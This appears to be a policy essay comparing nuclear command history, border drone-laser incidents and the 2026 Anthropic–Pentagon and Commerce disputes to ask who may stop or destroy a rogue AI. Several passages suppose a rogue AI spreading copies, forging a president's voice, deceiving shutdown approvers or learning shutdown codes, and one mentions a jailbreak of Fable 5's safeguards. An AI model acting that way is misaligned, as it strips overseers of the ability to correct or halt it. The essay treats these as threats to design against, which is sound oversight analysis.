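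The FAA apparently couldn't forbid the use of the laser, so it closed the airspace instead, without telling the White House beforehand. El Paso's mayor said medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. When officials can object to an order only by shutting down something else, the shutdown may do a lot of damage.

A second closure followed in Texas that month, reportedly after the military used a laser on a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. In March, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reported that the two agencies would test the laser together. The first closure took longer to explain, and in June a New Mexico congressman was still trying to make the Pentagon report on its coordination with other agencies, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

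The military was using a laser on the border again by late August. Officials told CBS News that the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). They did not initially say which country's airspace the first three were in (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*).

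### What advance delegation gains and loses

Delegating authority saves time. On September 11, 2001, an order from the White House might have come too late even if it had been relayed perfectly. American presidents delegated some nuclear decisions during the Cold War for similar reasons. But delegation helps only if the people given the authority know they have it. NORAD's rules may already have allowed its commander to act that morning, and it took regular drills after the attacks to make delegation usable.

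These cases don't really support the usual objection that a subordinate knows less than a president. On 11 September, the people in the shelter under the White House had some of the worst information in the system, and Cheney ordered attacks from there on a plane that had already crashed and on an ambulance helicopter. Biden had most of a day to decide and probably still approved an attack on a harmless balloon. A pilot close enough to see the target would have helped more than seniority or extra time did.

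The narrower mandate is a more serious problem. Border officers at El Paso were looking for drones, while the FAA was responsible for the airliners nearby. Brett Velicovich, who founded a drone company, told The Independent that the government should "simplify the authorities for who is really in charge". One clear chain of command would have helped in 2001, but if a single chain had run through the Pentagon in El Paso, the laser might have been fired beside a busy airport with nobody in a position to object.

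Arnold's approach is a sensible model for orders to stop an AI system. A junior official could suspend the system's accounts at once and seek approval within hours. Delegating authority in advance to order destruction is much harder to defend. In Brown's hypothetical case, the agent spread over several weeks, which is plenty of time to reach a president. If a faster system left only minutes, officials would also have little chance to confirm where its copies were.

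Orders would also be harder to authenticate. Eberhart's crews had to guard against an impostor on the radio. A rogue AI might imitate a president's voice to issue a false order or cancel a genuine one. Whoever holds delegated authority would need a way to check orders without using any network the AI could have entered.

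## Scientists, soldiers and presidents in control of nuclear weapons

Physicists helped persuade the American government to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. By the time it worked, the Army controlled it, and some of the same physicists were trying unsuccessfully to get a message about it to President Harry Truman. In August 1945, Truman reserved for himself the authority to order any further use of the bomb. Later presidents have kept that authority, although no statute gives it to them.

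### The Manhattan Project's chain of command

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. In September 1942 the Army put it under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had run the construction of the Pentagon. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, the new structure included a Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and the civilian office that ran wartime research. Vannevar Bush, who headed that office, hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions.

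J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. Groves and James Conant, a chemist who advised the government, signed his letter of appointment. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) made him responsible for meeting the committee's goals "at the earliest possible dates" and for the secrecy of his civilian staff and their families. A commanding officer who reported directly to Groves ran the soldiers and guards. Oppenheimer could decide a great deal about how to build the bomb, but the letter gave him no part in deciding whether to use it.

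### What the scientists asked for in 1945

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up an Interim Committee of senior officials and science administrators in May 1945 to recommend how to use the bomb. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as the Scientific Panel. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that on 31 May Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first. Others feared that the bomb might fail to explode, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration might waste the shock of a surprise attack. The committee favoured an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and Stimson told Truman so on 6 June.

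When Compton reported this to his colleagues in Chicago, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a second opinion. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the world's nations in a desert or on a barren island. Mostly for strategic reasons, the group opposed a surprise attack. They argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, and that without an agreement there would be an arms race. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They also wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the decision, rather than "military tacticians alone".

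Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he gave it to one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Stimson may never have seen the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main writer, later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the group.

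The Scientific Panel (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) advised on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work beforehand and asking how they could all cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed about using the bomb, but reduced the second recommendation to having Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviets. The panel's advice had the most effect where it matched what the committee already wanted.

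Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped write the Franck Report, tried to reach Truman directly. An early draft of his appeal, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. Szilard softened it to attract more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he first published detailed surrender terms and Japan refused them.

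Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Stimson's assistant then filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. About a month after signing the panel's advice on the same question, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures at Los Alamos, saying that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure.

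Lists in the government's files later classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. That is plausible, though the lists alone don't prove it. Most signers did not work on weapons after the war, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

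### Truman takes the decision for himself

Groves wrote the order to bomb Japan, and Stimson approved it on 25 July 1945. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb), Truman never approved the order in writing, and Groves later described the President's part as "one of noninterference". The order, quoted in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), named four possible target cities and told the Air Force to drop additional bombs as soon as they were ready. In effect, it delegated authority in advance with no end date, so nobody had to go back to Truman before bombing Nagasaki.

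Stimson vetoed Kyoto, Japan's most cherished cultural centre, as a target. Unlike Franck's and Szilard's objections, his changed the plan, because the order needed his approval.

On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, wrote back that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and he didn't like killing "all those kids".

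### Civilian custody

After the war, Congress had to decide whether soldiers or civilians would run the atomic programme. Scientists in Chicago campaigned for a civilian bill, and Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the Franck Report to support the campaign. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that censors removed several political passages. One was a sentence expressing fear that a surprise attack would make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent". Congress passed the civilian bill. The campaign was only one influence, but public lobbying seems to have worked better for the scientists than sending memos up the Army's chain of command.

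The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode. It could build bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The President could also direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". Congress did not specify who could order an attack.

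Custody mattered because early bombs had no locks, and anyone who had one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked about giving the bombs to the military. Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. On 21 July he heard both sides and refused the transfer. He said "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Three days later, he publicly called custody one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948).

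In May 1948 the Secretary of the Army asked for a study of who could authorise a nuclear attack, and noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do it on their own initiative. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to the President. Two years later the White House wrongly claimed that the President had this authority "by law". The argument that it comes from his role as commander in chief appeared only later.

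Civilian custody did not last. Truman let the military have only nine complete weapons, starting in 1951. Under his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, new designs sealed the fissile core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer hold it separately. Planners also feared that an attack would leave no time to collect bombs from a civilian store. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons. Officers still needed authority from the President to use them.

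### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, says that nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate order arrives and never go off without one, and that these two demands conflict. Extra locks and approvers make unauthorised use less likely, but they also make a valid order more likely to fail, especially after an attack has killed some of the approvers. Knight-Boyle quotes Feaver calling the history of nuclear command "an incremental, almost trial-and-error kind of approach".

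Permissive action links are coded locks built into nuclear weapons to help ensure they are never used without authorization. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had close access to some of them. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The troops who hold the weapon receive the code from their superiors only when it is released for use. A correct code unlocks the weapon even if the order is unwise or the sender had no right to send it.

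The US Navy did not use code locks on its missile submarines during the Cold War. A crew that had lost contact with the shore could not have received a code, so the Navy relied on procedures that required several people to act together.

Eisenhower delegated authority in advance to meet the demand for "always". The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* includes a February 1957 draft titled "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons". Eisenhower approved a version that year. That version and the instructions that followed allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when they had no time or no means to reach the President. He formally kept the authority, but the commanders would have made the decision. Later presidents narrowed these permissions and looked for better ways to prevent unauthorised use.

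Today only the President can order a nuclear attack. He may consult anyone, but he needs nobody's agreement, not even the Secretary of Defense's. Officers may refuse an illegal order. A military aide follows the President with a bag known as the football, which, according to the National Security Archive (2025), holds war plans, emergency procedures and arrangements for communicating with the Pentagon and key allies. The President also carries a card with codes that prove his identity. After President Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from a bin.

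Allies have no veto either. In 1943 the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. By 1950 Truman would say only that he wished to keep the British prime minister informed.

Knight-Boyle argues that the reason for this arrangement has reversed. Truman wanted to stop generals from using the bomb unnecessarily, whereas the main argument now is that one person can respond to an attack faster than a group. Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, likewise thinks that people who ask what would stop a president from starting a nuclear war have the logic of the system backwards. In a recent poll, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with one person having this power. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* finds that most presidents were horrified by the plans for nuclear war and tried to avoid it. That is some reassurance, but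 the system depends on the next president feeling the same way.

An AI shutdown mechanism would face the same dilemma. It should always work when the right official orders a shutdown, but never for a hacker, a panicking employee or an AI system forging an order. Requiring two approvals would protect against forgery, but a rogue system could then prevent a shutdown by deceiving or cutting off either approver. A nuclear weapon does nothing without its code, but an AI system would keep running if its off switch broke. Engineers could instead make the system stop unless someone regularly renewed its permission to run, though this would suit an experimental model better than one a hospital depends on. Ensuring that an order works should take priority over preventing misuse when the order is to stop a system, but not when it is to destroy one, where preventing misuse should come first.

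### The Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters, and Oppenheimer became its first chairman. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Truman was entitled to reject this advice, and in January 1950 he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb anyway.

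In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges cited both his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case for about four weeks in April and May 1954. All three members considered him loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance. The commissioners then ruled against him four to one, a day before his consulting contract ran out. Most of them cited his associations and "defects" of character, including lies he had told to security officers, and denied that they were punishing him for his opinions.

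He had lied, and a government can reasonably expect someone who knows its secrets to be honest about security. But the government had known about most of his past for years and had kept using his advice. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb very likely played a part, since it was in the charges and witnesses spent so much time on it. The decision ended his career as a government adviser.

In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, because the process was flawed and broke the commission's own rules. The reversal repaired his reputation, but he had been dead for 55 years and could no longer advise the government. An official considering an attack on a data centre would need engineers to say if it wouldn't work, and they might keep quiet if they expected to lose their clearances for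 speaking up.

### Advising without deciding

The Franck Report was largely right about the arms race, but this is not a strong reason to have let scientists decide whether to use the bomb. They disagreed with each other, and the most senior of them supported dropping it. If the choice had belonged to Oppenheimer's panel, the United States would probably still have bombed Hiroshima. Compton and colleagues admitted they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. Voters can remove a president for a terrible decision, but not a laboratory director. Franck and Szilard wanted political leaders to consider their arguments before deciding, and neither asked for a veto.

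They had no way to make that happen. Groves wanted to use the bomb, and he controlled how an objection could reach the President. The Interim Committee had discussed a demonstration before Franck wrote his report, so it had heard part of the case, but that doesn't excuse keeping the petition from the person it was addressed to. Rabinowitch recalled that the group never got any reaction from Washington.

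One possible remedy is the right of appeal that the 1946 Act gave the military. A Military Liaison Committee could take its objections to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either of them could refer the matter to the President for a final decision. The scientists' advisory committee had no similar right. A law on rogue AI could give one to a developer's safety researchers, so that their written objections reached the authorising official unedited and the official had to answer in writing. In an emergency lasting minutes, the official would have to answer afterwards, but the researchers could still object to a plan for destroying a particular site while there was time to change it.

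### Where the comparison fails

Truman could keep the bombs from the military because the government owned them. The Act banned private ownership of fissile material, and in his 1948 statement Truman said public ownership should continue until the technology was better understood. The most powerful AI models belong to companies, which run them on their own or rented computers. A president who wanted Truman's kind of control would first have to take possession of the models or force their owners to cooperate.

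Possessing an AI system gives less control than possessing a nuclear weapon because the system's weights can be copied. Franck and colleagues suggested that international inspectors could keep "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". Inspectors might count advanced chips in a similar way, but they could not account for every copy of a model's weights.

Truman's rule that only the President could order the use of nuclear weapons made restraint the default, because a weapon normally stays unused until he acts. If only the President could shut down a rogue AI, the system would keep running until he acted. The rule therefore suits orders to destroy a system much better than orders to stop one. It would already apply to a proposal to use the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst against a rogue AI, since only the President could order the burst.

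Permissive action links were designed to guard nuclear weapons against thieves, allied soldiers and disobedient officers. The designers of an AI shutdown mechanism would also have to guard against the AI itself, which might try to learn the shutdown code, a threat that warheads did not pose.

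## Anthropic and the Pentagon on who controls a model in military use

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because the company would not let the military use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain under a different law.

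Unlike the atomic bomb, Claude belonged to a company and came with a contract.

### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

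Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave its commercial customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons choose and attack people by themselves. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using the model and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions.

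In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

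Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. A developer is well placed to judge its model's reliability because it has tested the model, but it has no special authority on the legal and political questions that surveillance raises.

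The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about what the military would do with it.

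### The order to stop using Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

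Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the supply-chain designation, also on social media, and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

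The government's personnel office obeyed at once and blocked Claude, and its nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders within days. Law firms warned clients that they might have to reconsider working with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the wider boycott.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was based on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic then gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and a new version must pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone installs it.

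The Pentagon had not given Anthropic a chance to answer the memo. A cabinet officer had acted against the company partly because of a claim that it could shut Claude off, which it couldn't do. The Pentagon dropped that claim in later filings and argued instead that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned".

### The California rulings and the refused stay

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. In California, it argued that the government had punished it for its views, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its legal authority. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations while the case continued. Judges grant preliminary injunctions only when the plaintiff has a good chance of winning.

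The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* acknowledged "an important public debate" over military AI but did not settle it. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and hire another supplier by ordinary lawful means.

Anthropic challenged the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while considering the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war. They gave more weight to the second concern, but sped up the case. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, calling the decision "a resounding victory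 for military readiness". The court had not yet ruled whether the designation was lawful.

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims:

- **Retaliation.** Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's order accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions themselves had been in place for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk.
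- **Due process.** The government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before cutting it off, unless there was an emergency, and it had shown none. Lin thought that the company could easily have corrected the mistake about the off switch.
- **The statute.** The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read that as meaning covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Nor had Hegseth properly considered milder measures.

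Lin also thought that the official reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. These exchanges make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

Anthropic lost its broader argument that the President had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her judgment protected the company from punishment but gave it no say over military operations.

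### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product and disrupt how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

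The majority's reading is broad enough that a Defense Secretary could apply it to almost any developer, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The majority required the Secretary's decision to be reasonable, but it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same record. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin seems to have considered the same two incidents and given them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned a military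 contractor about an operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim because it thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. It also held that skipping the required advance procedures was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority said its decision was compatible with Lin's because the statutes differ. That explains why the courts reached different results on what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive, though they were reviewing different orders.

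On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban.

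Neither court decided who may order a military AI system to stop when it malfunctions. They also did not decide whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

### Commanders or suppliers

The first argument for the government's position is accountability, since neither voters nor the President can dismiss the head of a software company. A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know that it will work. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold a technology, alter it, or set conditions on its use can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The Pentagon worried that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission.

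Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be right. Anthropic may have offered the call as a way to be flexible, but a commander waiting for an answer would reasonably see it as a veto.

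Amodei argued that a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. He did not claim that Anthropic had the right to run military operations, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's engineers had also studied how Claude fails, so the company had knowledge that a commander lacks.

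A company that can refuse a use before deployment has much less power than one that can switch off a system during a battle, since the commander can still plan around the refusal or buy from someone else. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, which makes it harder to call Anthropic's terms a veto over the military. His argument would be stronger if only one company made a good enough model, or if all the leading companies imposed the same restriction, because company executives would then be setting limits on national defence that no voter had approved.

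The better rule is probably to let suppliers negotiate restrictions openly beforehand but give them no power to interrupt a lawful operation because they disapprove of it. This rule does not cover cases in which the system itself goes wrong.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon and which kinds of target it may attack, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

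The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to turn a system's functions on and off, and the system must display its status in a way they can understand. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

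Senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The supplier has no vote at either stage and no role in deciding whether to deactivate a weapon in the field.

These rules would not cover many of the ways a military AI could go rogue. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that broke into the wrong network or a model that gave intelligence analysts false information. Anthropic's contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for both cyber operations and intelligence analysis.

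A memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, or whether the revision will change who in the chain of command can order a system to stop.

### Who could stop a malfunctioning military AI

If an agent running on Claude Gov began copying files without permission, the operator would most likely notice first and could end the session or revoke the agent's access. If the agent had reached other systems, the commander could order every unit to stop using it and tell network staff to disconnect the machines. The contractor or cloud company hosting the model might have to help.

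Anthropic could do very little about a model in military use. It cannot see the military's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor gives them, and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore cannot take the third step on Brown's escalation ladder, in which the developer shuts down the model. It can, however, suspend a model for everyone on its commercial service, as it did after the Commerce Department's June order.

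Michael's memo treated a developer's off switch as a danger, which it could be in a battle. But without one, the people who best understand the model can't stop it if it malfunctions. They can control it only before deployment, by training it to refuse certain actions. Like the limits loaded into a rocket's flight safety computer, those refusals may not fit an emergency that nobody foresaw.

Commanders have good reasons to keep the final decision. Stopping a system in combat can kill people, for example if an air defence system is switched off while missiles are on their way, and a commander is more likely than a supplier to know what depends on the system. But a commander in the middle of a mission has a reason to explain away signs of trouble, much as the scientist at White Sands wanted to launch despite the wind. The operator may also not recognise a malfunction, particularly if the system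 is producing plausible but false reports.

Letting the supplier raise the alarm, but not shut the system off, would help with both problems. Anthropic already holds a Top Secret facility clearance, so the Pentagon could let a few cleared engineers see the monitor's scores and some of the system's logs. If they saw signs of a malfunction, they could contact a duty officer outside the unit using the model, who would have standing authority to pause it. The Pentagon would have to share more information about its operations than it does now, and trusting Anthropic with it would be difficult after a year of calling the company a threat to national security.

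## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the last of its restrictions 18 days later.

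Officials worried that people would use the models to break into computers. Neither model had gone rogue, and Anthropic could shut them down at any time. But a government official had overruled a developer about whether a model was safe to keep running, and an official facing a rogue AI might have to do the same.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

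Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the order.

The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware reported. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. According to CEPA's summary of Anthropic's account, officials gave the company a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.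 These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company that thinks a flaw is trivial could refuse to withdraw its product and still feel that it had no fair chance to discuss the problem.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

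Lutnick's letter covered any "foreign person", which in export law includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. That included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, but a user's location doesn't reveal their nationality. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone, including American users, whom the letter did not mention.

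### An export licence used as an off switch

The order required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model, though many reports described it as a ban or a command to disable the models. Bloomberg obtained the text, which News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

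Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

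The regulation concerns spies in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export at all. When someone in Canada sends Fable a question, the answer crosses the border but the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be a considerable stretch to call an answer a release of the model, since the user never sees its weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote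 use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

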